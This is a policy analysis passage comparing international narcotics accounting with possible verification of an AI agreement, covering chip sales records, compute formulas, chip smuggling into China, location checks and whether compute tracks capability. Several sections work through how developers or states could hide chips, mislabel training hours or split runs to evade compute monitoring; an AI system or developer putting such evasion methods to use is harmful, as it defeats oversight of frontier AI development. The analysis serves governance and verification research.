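Exporting states, not the Board, enforce the limit on a country's imports. The Board has no officers to stop shipments and does not need them, because an official in the exporting country can block a sale by declining to issue a document. Under Article 21, if trade returns show that a country has bought more of a drug than its total allowance, the Board may notify exporting states. Parties that receive the notice must then refuse further exports of that drug to that country for the rest of the year, except under a supplementary estimate or where the exporter judges the export essential to treat the sick.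 This is probably the closest the Board comes to having a binding power, though the treaty imposes the duty on the exporters and does not require the country that overbought to do anything.

### A year's morphine in kilograms

Suppose Eastland makes no morphine and buys all it needs from Westland and Midland. It starts the year with 10 kg in stock. Its estimate lists 100 kg for consumption and a planned stock of 20 kg on 31 December. Its import ceiling is therefore 110 kg, which covers 100 kg for patients and 10 kg to build up the stock.

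In March Westland ships 60 kg to Eastland. In September Midland ships another 65 kg, which takes Eastland 15 kg over its ceiling. Eastland's ministry should have noticed, since it issued both import certificates. Midland's officials have a valid certificate for 65 kg and Eastland's estimate of 110 kg, but they don't know about the sale from Westland. Each exporter can stay within the buyer's estimate while the two together exceed it, which is one reason someone has to collect all the figures in one place.

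Eastland's return shows only 50 kg arriving from Midland.

| Kilograms of morphine | Eastland's first return | Corrected return |
|---|---|---|
| Stock on 1 January | 10 | 10 |
| Imports from Westland | 60 | 60 |
| Imports from Midland | 50 | 65 |
| Consumption | 100 | 100 |
| Stock on 31 December | 20 | 35 |
| Excess over the 110 kg ceiling | 0 | 15 |

The first return balances, so anyone who checked it by itself would pass it. The Board finds the problem only because Midland's return shows 65 kg, and it writes to both governments. Midland sends a copy of the export authorisation, on which Eastland's customs service had confirmed that 65 kg arrived. Eastland then searches its warehouse, finds a 15 kg crate that a clerk never entered, and corrects its return.

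Next year Eastland again needs 100 kg for patients. It needs nothing extra for its stock, and the Board deducts the 15 kg excess, so its ceiling is 85 kg. With 35 kg in the warehouse and 85 kg of imports, it can supply its patients and finish the year with the planned 20 kg. The deduction works more as an accounting correction than as a penalty, because it removes nothing Eastland had a legitimate use for.

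The first return and the mismatch would have looked the same if an official had sold the 15 kg to traffickers. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to check whether the crate is in the warehouse, and the Board has to rely on Eastland's own inspectors for that.

The Board gets trade figures sooner than figures for consumption and stocks. Trade returns for the third quarter are due by the end of October, so the Board could spot the overshoot in November and ask exporters to stop selling. Consumption and stock figures are not due until the following June, so half of the year the deduction applies to may be over before the Board can calculate it exactly.

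### What a mismatch proves

Suppose that 5 per cent of states cheat, that a mismatch appears for 80 per cent of the cheats, and that ordinary mistakes produce one for 20 per cent of honest states. Out of 1,000 returns, 50 come from cheats and 40 of those show a mismatch. The other 950 are honest, but 190 of them show a mismatch too. The chance that a mismatch means cheating is

40 / (40 + 190) ≈ 17 per cent.

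If a board announced a breach every time two figures disagreed, it would be wrong about five times in six. Matching figures are more informative, because only 10 of the 770 returns without a mismatch (1.3 per cent) come from states that cheat. Agreement between a state's records and its partners' is therefore fairly good evidence that the state is honest about its trade.

The assumed 20 per cent is close to what the Board sees. INCB opened inquiries with 32 countries about discrepancies in the narcotics trade for 2023, about a fifth of the number that filed full trade returns. By November 2024, 21 had replied. They blamed clerical errors, products entered without the proper label, and transit countries listed as trading partners. INCB does not list diversion among the causes, but governments supplied these explanations themselves. When a country stood by its figures, the Board followed up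 with its trading partner.

Mismatches are much more common for psychotropic substances. The Board identified 685 cases for 2023, involving 117 countries and territories, when only 177 had filed annual returns. If honest states produced a mismatch 60 per cent of the time, the same calculation would give a 7 per cent chance that a state with a mismatch was cheating, only slightly above the 5 per cent the Board started with. Careless bookkeeping by honest states therefore makes it harder to find the dishonest ones.

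Following up a mismatch can make it much stronger evidence of cheating. Suppose that when the Board writes to states about mismatches, honest states clear up nine in ten by producing documents, and cheats clear up three in ten. That leaves 19 honest states and 28 cheats, so the chance that a remaining state is cheating rises to about 60 per cent. This would justify pressing a government hard, but it would be a weak basis for a public accusation. Governments do object when they think the Board has concluded too much from other people's records. CND Blog's *Plenary* (2026), a set of civil-society notes on the UN drugs commission's March 2026 meeting, records China's complaint that the Board's latest report had traced chemicals to China in cases that nobody had verified.

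### Who files

All of these checks depend on returns, which many governments file late or not at all. INCB asked for annual narcotics returns for 2023 by 30 June 2024. Only 99 governments, or 46 per cent, met the deadline, down from 117 the year before. By November the total had reached 161, and 53 governments had still not filed. Similarly, 158 governments had sent all four quarterly trade returns for 2023, and 167 had sent estimates for 2025.

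The problem persists. According to CND Blog, the United States complained at the March 2026 meeting that fewer than half of member states had met the deadline for their estimates and a quarter had not filed. It also said that 27 states had sent no information on precursors for more than ten years. These reports are compulsory, so many countries are in breach of the system's simplest duty.

The cross-check can still work when many governments fail to file full trade returns. If the governments that filed them were a random 74 per cent of all countries, both partners in a sale would report it about 55 per cent of the time (0.74²), and at least one would report it about 93 per cent of the time (1 − 0.26²). The board needs both reports to find a mismatch, but the exporter's report alone is enough to show that a buyer has exceeded its ceiling. Coverage is probably higher when measured by weight,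 because most of the countries that make or trade large amounts of drugs do file.

INCB is also concerned about the quality of some of the data it receives, "in particular data from major producing and manufacturing countries". This is more troubling than a missing return from a small island, which is easy to notice and usually involves few drugs. An inaccurate return from a large manufacturer may cover several tonnes, some of which never leave the country and so don't appear in any other country's return.

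The Board also has a lot of routine work. It says it reviewed nearly 600 supplementary estimates a year between 2019 and 2023, in addition to the annual estimates. In 2024 it asked 18 countries about possible excess imports or exports in the previous year, and six had answered by November. The Board can ask again, but a government that ignores its letters for a few months seems to face few consequences.

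### Diversion from legal trade

The case for the system starts with the second half of the 1920s, when, by a League of Nations estimate, at least 100 tonnes of opiates passed from licensed factories into the illicit trade. Much of it left Europe legally, because many destination countries did not require import certificates. A factory at Naarden in the Netherlands sold tonnes of heroin to East Asia in this way. The 1925 convention, which took effect in 1928, made the certificates compulsory for its parties. The 1931 convention, which took effect in 1933, added estimates that limited manufacture and, as Boister notes, required each party to set up a national drug agency.

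By the mid-1930s, League officials reported that little was leaking from licensed factories any more. The 1931 convention can't have been the only reason. The world's legal heroin output had already fallen from about nine tonnes in 1926 to about one tonne in 1931, two years before the convention took effect, so import certificates and tighter national rules must explain much of the improvement. Traffickers also set up clandestine factories to replace the licensed ones, so people could still buy heroin.

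Psychotropic substances are a clearer comparison. The 1971 convention does not require import and export authorisations for drugs in its two least restrictive schedules, which include common sedatives such as diazepam. According to INCB, traffickers diverted these drugs from legal trade on a large scale in the 1970s and 1980s. From 1985 the UN's Economic and Social Council asked governments to require the authorisations anyway, and every major trading country now does. In recent years the Board has identified only one diversion of a psychotropic substance from international trade. Other things also changed over those decades, but the drugs stayed in legal trade and the authorisations were the main new obstacle to diversion.

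Governments' estimates for psychotropic substances, called "assessments", are voluntary, and 64 governments had not fully revised theirs for at least three years. In 310 cases in 2023, a country imported more of a substance than its assessment allowed. The Board still found almost no diversion. Requiring two governments to approve each shipment may therefore prevent more diversion than setting an accurate annual ceiling.

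For precursors, the Board has gone further and built an online system in which exporters announce shipments before they leave. It handled nearly 28,000 shipments in 2024. In March 2025 governments used it to stop three tonnes of a fentanyl precursor, enough for an estimated 1.4 to 3.3 tonnes of fentanyl, according to the UN Information Service. The system is much faster than comparing quarterly returns, and it can stop a diversion before it happens. But traffickers can avoid border checks by buying the chemicals in their own country. The Board acknowledges that a significant share of the chemicals that police seize comes from domestic distribution, which only national governments can regulate.

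The Board says that diversion of legally produced drugs into illicit channels is "very low". This is probably true of international trade. The Board cannot prove it, because it can count only the diversions that somebody detects, but large-scale diversion from legal trade would have to go unnoticed in two governments' records year after year. Traffickers also have less need of legal supplies when illicit producers can meet the demand. The claim is much harder to defend if it covers all legally produced drugs, wherever they end up.

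### Oxycodone in the United States

From the late 1990s, American doctors prescribed far more opioid painkillers, especially oxycodone. Deaths involving prescription opioids rose from about 3,400 in 1999 to about 17,000 in 2017. The drugs came mostly from licensed factories, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) set a quota for how much they could make. The US Justice Department's inspector general found in 2019 that the DEA had raised the oxycodone quota by more than 400 per cent between 2002 and 2013. INCB reports that world manufacture of oxycodone peaked in 2013 at 138.1 tonnes.

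The United States had to file estimates that covered its share of this oxycodone, and the Board had to confirm or dispute them. INCB's report for 2024 does not give the American estimates for those years or show whether the Board challenged them. If the estimates were high enough to cover the output, the Board either accepted them or objected without effect. If the output exceeded the estimates, the deductions failed to stop it from growing. Both possibilities reflect poorly on the system, but the first seems more likely, because the DEA handles both the quotas and the reports to the Board and had good reason to keep them consistent.

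The Board could have required the United States to explain its estimates, and it could have published a lower figure of its own. It warned about prescription drug abuse in its annual reports, but to dispute the estimates it would have needed to know better than the American authorities how much oxycodone American patients needed. Regulators had approved the drug and doctors were prescribing it. World output of oxycodone had fallen to 69.5 tonnes by 2022, which the Board attributes to stricter controls in the affected countries.

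The definition of consumption explains how the Board's returns could look normal during all this. When a clinic in Florida sold oxycodone for cash to people who resold it, the tablets had already counted as medical consumption, so the diversion happened after the last point the returns cover. Even if manufacturers had reported every kilogram correctly and exporters of the raw material had confirmed what they sold, the figures would still have shown a large and growing medical need.

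### Countries with too little morphine

A low estimate can do harm too. If a country's hospitals need 50 kg of morphine but the health ministry estimates 10 kg because the hospitals used that much last year, exporters have to stop at 10 kg unless the ministry files a supplementary estimate. The next year, officials will again see that the country used only 10 kg. The exporters' and importer's figures match, so the Board has no discrepancy to investigate.

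The shortages of opioid painkillers are severe. INCB counts standard daily doses per million people per day, and considers 100 to 200 inadequate and fewer than 100 very inadequate. In 2023 the average was 42 in Africa and 43 in South Asia. According to the CND Blog's notes on the March 2026 meeting, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime said that 7 per cent of the world's population consumes 90 per cent of these drugs, measured in morphine equivalent.

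Raw material is not scarce. World stocks rose in 2023, and factories made 178.8 tonnes of morphine, of which patients received only about 32.5 tonnes as morphine. In its report for 2025, INCB says the disparity may come from estimates that do not reflect medical needs. Low estimates are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because governments can raise them at any time of year. INCB also points to commercial interests, a lack of training and national regulations. A country would gain little from a higher estimate if its doctors were afraid to prescribe morphine or its hospitals could not pay for it.

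Here the Board can at least compare reported consumption with population size, a yardstick that does not come from the health ministry. A country using a fifth of the adequate level almost certainly has patients in untreated pain. Under Article 12 the Board could publish a higher estimate than the government's, but that would only permit exporters to sell more. Somebody in the country would still have to order, pay for and prescribe the morphine. The Board's main response has been to train officials to make better estimates; in 2024 its courses reached 1,462 officials from 154 countries.

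## Whether AI chips and computing can be accounted for in the same way

The drug accounts work because two governments hold matching records of a morphine shipment. An AI board would need similar records for chips and the calculations they do. Companies and governments already hold much of this information, but no law yet requires them to send it to an international body, and the information becomes scarcer at each step from the factory to the training run.

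### Five kinds of record

| Record | Who holds it | Who else could report it | Law needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers' sales | Chip designers and the factories that make chips for them | Memory suppliers, server builders and buyers, often in other countries | Duty to report units by model and buyer |
| Export licences | Licensing office of the exporting state | The importing state, if it issues certificates | Licence or notice for every large shipment |
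| Import declarations | Customs service of the importing state | Customs service of the exporting state | A separate customs code for AI chips and servers |
| Register of data centres | Operators | Power companies and permit offices, normally in the same state | Duty to report chips by site every year |
| Declared training runs | Developers | The cloud company, if the developer rents its chips; otherwise nobody | Duty to report compute, dates and location |

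Chip sales leave the best paper trail. Nvidia designs its chips in California, TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and other companies supply the memory. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explained that a chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Each sale gives smugglers an opportunity, but it also leaves an invoice in both the buyer's and the seller's records.

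A board could also check a chipmaker's declared output against its suppliers' reported sales of parts. Three companies, two of them South Korean, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and Nvidia's B200 uses eight stacks of it. If the memory makers reported selling Nvidia eight million stacks for B200s, Nvidia could have made up to a million of the chips. A declared output of 700,000 would need an explanation, which might be that Nvidia had not yet used all the memory.

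Some chips are never sold to customers, because Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centres. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its own chips. The best outside record of these chips may be the invoice from the factory that made them. That factory usually belongs to TSMC, which is based in Taiwan. Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations, so an agreement negotiated at the UN would need a special arrangement to receive TSMC's figures. The World Trade Organization was able to include Taiwan by admitting it as a customs territory.

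Export licences are an incomplete record of chip shipments. A licence shows that a government allowed a shipment, not that the shipment took place, and American law requires one only for certain destinations and buyers. Chips can also travel from Taiwan to a server builder in a third country and on to a buyer without entering the United States, so it is unclear which government should count as the exporter. The drug treaty avoids this problem because each consignment has one exporting and one importing government. An AI agreement could copy the treaty's import certificates, but the drafters would have to decide who issues the matching export authorisation. Some transit countries have started keeping their own records. Malaysia, for example, has required a permit since July 2025 to export or tranship high-performance American AI chips.

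Customs services could supply the matching import figures, but their shared international codes do not separate AI servers from other computers. Registers of data centres also lack some of the information needed. The European Union requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use to a European database, but not how many AI chips they have.

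### The arithmetic of compute accounting

Compute accounting means reconciling the chips that a state or firm holds, and the hours they ran, with the work it declares. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain to developers what the EU's AI Act expects of them. In an annex, the European Commission gives the formula

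C = N × L × H × U,

where C is training compute, N the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H each chip's top speed and U the share of that speed the chips actually reach. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. The run uses

100,000 × (7.776 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

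The Commission also accepts an estimate based on the model's design. For many language models, the number of operations is about six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with a trillion weights and 50 trillion tokens would need about 3 × 10^26 operations, which agrees with the hardware figure. A developer that wanted to understate its run would have to falsify both calculations consistently, but with some care it could do so, because it supplies all the numbers.

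Even an honest report is approximate. The Commission lets developers use any method they judge accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report. A developer that honestly reported 8 × 10^24 operations could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of the 100,000 chips escape the accounts for a year. Those 5,000 chips could perform

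5,000 × (3.15 × 10^7) × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is about six times the European threshold of 10^25, but less than two thirds of the American threshold of 10^26. An account with a 5 per cent gap would therefore be useless for checking the European threshold, but would seem just good enough for the American one.

This margin disappears if the chips use a less precise number format. The assumed speed is about that of an Nvidia H100 chip working with 16-bit numbers. The H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the format. At the same utilisation, the 5,000 missing chips could then perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year and exceed the American threshold too.

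| Missing chips needed to reach a threshold in a year | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers (10^15 operations a second) | about 800 | about 7,900 |
| 8-bit numbers (2 × 10^15 operations a second) | about 400 | about 4,000 |

These numbers do not depend on how many chips a country has, so the accounts must be more accurate for countries with more chips. In a country with 100,000 chips, the board could notice a gap of 7,900 without very accurate accounts. In a country with ten million, which the United States probably exceeds, the same gap is 0.08 per cent of the total.

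### Accounting for hours

A complete count of chips would still leave open what they did. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe data centres that keep a register of their chips' activities and use it to show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. The 100,000 chips provide 876 million chip-hours a year. An invented account, with 16-bit numbers and 40 per cent utilisation, might look like this:

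| Use | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Declared 90-day training run | 216 |
| Answering users' requests | 500 |
| Experiments and tests | 80 |
| Idle or under repair | 60 |
| Unexplained | 20 |
| Total | 876 |

A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, so the unexplained hours are too few to hide one. They would be enough for a run of about 2.9 × 10^25 operations.

The firm could hide training in the other rows. If it trained a second model for 70 million hours and entered the time under users' requests, the account would still balance. Even in honest accounts, the boundaries between categories are unclear, because the Commission's rules let developers exclude failed experiments and safety tests from the compute they report for a model, although both use chips.

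Scher and Thiergart propose to check such registers by re-running part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest comparing declared work with measurements such as power use, but say the technique still has unsolved problems. For either method, the AI board would need much more than paper records. With paper records alone, it could check whether the declared chips could have done the declared work, which would catch an impossible declaration but miss a false one that was plausible.

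### Few owners and very large buildings

A board would need accounts from only a few large owners to cover most of the world's AI compute. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. All five are American, so one American statute could require accounts for most of the total. Drug control never had a comparable advantage, but the board would depend heavily on one government. Smaller owners are harder to list, and Epoch AI puts part of the world's stock under "Other" because it lacks a full breakdown.

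The largest sites are also easy to see. They cost tens of billions of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and Epoch AI lists one in Indiana with more than 1,000 megawatts of computing equipment. Researchers can estimate the number of chips at such a site from satellite images. They count the cooling fans, work out how much heat the cooling equipment can remove, and divide the equivalent power by the power each chip needs. An H100 and its share of the other equipment need about 1.45 kilowatts, so researchers would estimate that a 145-megawatt site has about 100,000 chips.

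Local governments hold useful records as well. Backup diesel generators usually need an air-quality permit, and the application may state their number and power. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's total power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. These sources are independent of the company but not always of the state, since a government that meant to deceive the board could choose not to publish permits.

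As of 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 30 to 79 per cent. When the database began, its 13 American sites accounted for about 15 per cent. Some of the remaining capacity is missing only because Epoch concentrates on large sites, mostly in the United States and mostly opened since 2024, and has not yet examined many smaller ones. Epoch is a private group with no legal power to demand documents, so a board that also received national registers should do considerably better.

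These outside estimates are a fairly coarse check on the registers. Epoch finds that its estimate of the electrical capacity of a site's computing equipment is within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 per cent of the time. The number of chips is less certain, because Epoch often has to infer which type a site uses. A site that appears to hold 100,000 chips could easily hold 71,000 or 140,000. The board would have good reason to question the owner of such a site about a declaration of 50,000 chips, but satellite images would not reveal that the owner had left out 5,000.

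### Chips do not get used up

A patient can take a dose of morphine only once, but a chip that trains a model this year can train another next year. Suppose 100,000 new chips arrive in a country every year and 1 per cent of them escape the accounts. After five years 5,000 chips are missing, and unless they have broken down they can all still work together. An AI board would therefore have to watch the stock:

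chips at year end = chips at the start + new chips − exports − scrapped chips.

The narcotics board also collects stock figures. A small error in one year's drug accounts usually matters less the next year because people use up the drugs, but an error in the chip accounts remains until someone corrects it.

The opening stock is a problem because firms bought millions of chips before any agreement existed. The makers' sales records could give a reasonable starting figure, at least for chips sold since 2022. Scrapped chips may be a more lasting problem, because a firm could report that 3,000 old chips had gone for recycling and move them to another building. The agreement could require owners to return dead chips to the maker, or to destroy them before a witness from another country, but using a witness already goes slightly beyond a board that only reads reports.

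The durability of chips does help a monitor in one way. Nobody can count morphine that a patient has already swallowed, but a state that declares 60,000 chips should still be able to present them for counting years later.

### Chips that went missing

Smuggling of American chips into China gives some idea of how large the gaps can be. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip can count as more than one. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

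The researchers estimated the figure from both ends of the trade, much as the narcotics board compares exporters with importers. They got a median of about 530,000 from indictments and news reports on chips leaving legal supply chains, and about 700,000 from reports on the number of Chinese dealers and the size of their sales. Known allegations add up to nearly 300,000, and much of the uncertainty comes from guessing what share of the smuggling anyone has detected. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated a median of around 140,000 chips for 2024 alone.

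Even by Epoch's lower figure, the smuggled chips would be enough for about 36 separate clusters that could each reach 10^26 operations in a year at 16-bit speeds. But the chips are probably scattered among many buyers, and most may be doing ordinary work.

Comparing a company's chip imports with its installed servers can reveal chips that are unaccounted for, as it did with Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. According to press reports quoted by Epoch, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found servers equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unexplained. The same simple subtraction exposed Eastland's missing morphine. The gap does not prove that the chips went to China, and Epoch's model allows that none did. An AI board would have to ask the host government to find the chips, and could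 then compare the government's answer with the manufacturer's list.

Smuggling succeeds partly because only the exporting side objects to it. Epoch notes that Chinese law does not forbid the sale of chips exported in violation of American controls. Under an agreement with import certificates, China would have to record all arriving chips, whatever their route. If it did so honestly, its total would exceed what exporters had recorded sending it, and the difference would match shortfalls in the transit countries. Otherwise, the shortfalls would still show up, but only in transit countries that counted their installed chips carefully.

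Inspectors can also be deceived when they check paperwork against the hardware. In *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement*, Moolenaar describes an alleged $2.5 billion case in which smugglers moved serial-number labels onto fake servers to deceive American officers.

### Rules on where chips are

The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would require exporters to secure advanced chips with a mechanism for detecting whether someone has diverted them. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The department could choose among several mechanisms, including periodic on-site audits. Rehman objects that inspectors who arrive on a predictable date give smugglers time to rearrange the evidence,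 which seems a fair criticism.

In November, Congress was negotiating whether to include the bill in the annual defence act, with a final text expected in December. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

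Tavenner reports that Feldgoise and his colleagues compared five kinds of location check and found that only physical inspections and ping-based checks were currently good enough. A ping-based check times a signal from a trusted server to the chip and back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within four milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres away, allowing for the round trip. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Guangzhou, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. The check relies on the chip's secret key, and Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

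Feldgoise's group simulated more than ten million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. Location data from pings would be a very good source for an AI board because it would come from the hardware rather than the importing government. But under the American bill, the data would go to the Commerce Department, which would decide whether to share it. The quoted text also covers only chips in foreign countries, so an agreement that relied on this data would depend on the American government's assurances about chips in the United States.

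### Renting a chip in another country

A developer can train a model on chips in another country without importing the chips, by sending its program and data over the internet and downloading the finished weights. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that cloud companies have worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that selling computing power is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, which the US House passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to remote access. It was still moving through Congress in late July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). In June, two House members introduced a separate bill aimed at the same gap, the Cloud Security Act, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026).

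If a Chinese developer rents chips in Malaysia from a Singaporean company, each of the three governments could reasonably expect another to report the training run, so the agreement would have to say who must report it. It should probably require reports from both the host country and the developer's home country. Rental would then produce the pair of matching records that the drug accounts rely on, because the cloud company and its customer both keep a bill. A training run on rented foreign chips may therefore be easier to check from records than one in a developer's own building.

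A developer might try to avoid detection by splitting its work among cloud companies. If it rented 2,000 chips from each of four companies for a year, no single company would see a run above about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, though together they would reach 10^26. A board that received all four reports could add them up if they identified the customer and the customer had not used four shell companies. National law would have to require cloud companies to identify their customers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed such a rule for foreign customers, with a duty to report certain large training runs, but the department had not finalised the rule when President Biden left office a year later.

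### Lawful use and trade secrets

The fact that most use of AI chips is lawful does not rule out accounting for them, since most use of licensed morphine is lawful too. The harder problem is that chips can be misused without being moved. Illicit use of morphine generally requires somebody to move it, say from a warehouse to a dealer, which leaves the stock short. An unapproved training run can use the same chips, in the same building, that were used to answer customers' questions the week before. Epoch AI notes that the leading frontier developers do not use a great deal of the world's AI compute, so an account would have to cover many firms that have nothing to do with frontier models. A size limit would exempt most of them, but Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with around 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run.

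Commercial secrecy is a more practical obstacle. Chip makers often do not disclose exact sales, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, and cloud companies often keep secret which developer uses which data centre. The drug system partly protects firms by reporting national totals. That works poorly for AI, because in a country with one large developer the national total is that developer's figure, and rivals could use it to work out how quickly the company was expanding.

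Governments can deal with much of the confidentiality problem by law. The European Commission can already demand information from developers and must protect their trade secrets. An AI board could receive detailed reports in confidence and publish only its findings. With totals alone, it could not match a cloud company's billing records with a customer's.

### How much paper could establish

A board limited to paper records could check the trade in chips about as well as the narcotics board checks the trade in morphine, if states adopted import certificates and counted their chips every year. It would probably find a gap as large as Megaspeed's 50,000 chips, but it would have much more trouble finding a gap of 5,000, because chip accounts would contain honest errors, as the drug accounts do.

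But the training rule limits runs, not chip holdings. For a country with a few thousand chips, the accounts could establish compliance by showing that it lacked the capacity for a run above the threshold. For the United States and China, they could confirm only that each had enough chips for the runs it declared. Both countries have so many chips that a small accounting error could hide a forbidden run, or the run could be recorded as ordinary work. The second premise therefore holds reasonably well for chips that cross borders and for computing that firms rent abroad. It fails for a developer's run on its own chips at home, unless someone outside its government can examine the data centre's records or hardware.

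## Whether counted computing shows what an AI agreement limits

A proxy is something people measure because it usually changes along with something they care about but cannot easily measure. Doctors use body temperature as a proxy for infection. Temperature is cheap to measure and often a reliable sign, but some infections cause no fever, and a seriously ill patient who has taken paracetamol can have a normal temperature. A proxy fails when the thing it stands for changes and the measurement does not. This can happen because the two become less closely related over time, or because someone with a reason to keep the measurement low finds another way to get the same result.

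The third premise is that the quantity states report tracks what the agreement limits. For morphine, the two are the same. Read literally, the training rule also satisfies the premise, because it limits compute and states would report compute. But compute is only a proxy for dangerous capability, and, as Baker and colleagues point out, proving that a run used fewer than X operations does not show that X was the right limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes compute as an imperfect guide to capability, which is itself an imperfect guide to risk.

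Regulators had a good reason to use compute as a stand-in for capability. In pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains that the model's average prediction error, called the loss, fell predictably as compute rose. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observes that lawmakers in the United States, Europe and China largely assumed this would continue. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that a training threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and the models that developers can train below the threshold are not dangerous.

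### Cheaper training

Better methods and better data let a developer reach the same capability with less compute each year, but estimates of how much less vary enormously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that puts the yearly reduction at a factor of roughly 2 to 6, and Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less compute and found yearly reductions by factors of 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, though it describes this method as quite unreliable.

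Some of the disagreement comes from the size of the models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that a decade of progress may have made runs of 10^16 operations only 20 times more efficient, compared with an earlier general estimate of 22,000 times. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of each year's published methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If these gains multiply, the total is about 44 times in six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year. But their largest runs used 10^19 operations, and a threshold of 10^26 would apply to runs ten million times larger, where the gains are probably greater.

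Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. After two years, a run of 10^26 operations achieves what would once have taken

10^26 × 3² = 9 × 10^26 FLOP.

A fixed threshold therefore allows models that would originally have exceeded it by a wide margin. The last column of the table shows how far the threshold would have to fall to keep blocking them.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What 10^26 FLOP achieves after two years, in today's terms | Threshold needed after two years |
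|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | 9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 10 times | 10^28 | 10^24 |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10^29 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

Lowering the threshold makes it meaningful again but makes the chip accounts much less useful. At 16-bit speeds, a state would have to hide about 7,900 chips to reach 10^26 operations in a year, but only about 880 to reach 1.1 × 10^25. A board that could barely detect 7,900 missing chips would have little chance of detecting 880.

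Past trends may also be a poor guide. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining record of the company's models (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). It gives the log-perplexity, or loss, of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated from this record that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

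That does not mean training became seven times more efficient, because loss can also fall when a developer spends more compute. A threshold would catch the extra compute but miss better use of it, and the trend in loss alone does not separate the two. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, plausibly argues that OpenAI was mostly catching up, applying two years of research at once after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts. Unless Ord is right, anyone who had set a threshold in January 2026 by extending OpenAI's earlier trend would have badly underestimated what the company trained that year.

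### Capability from other sources

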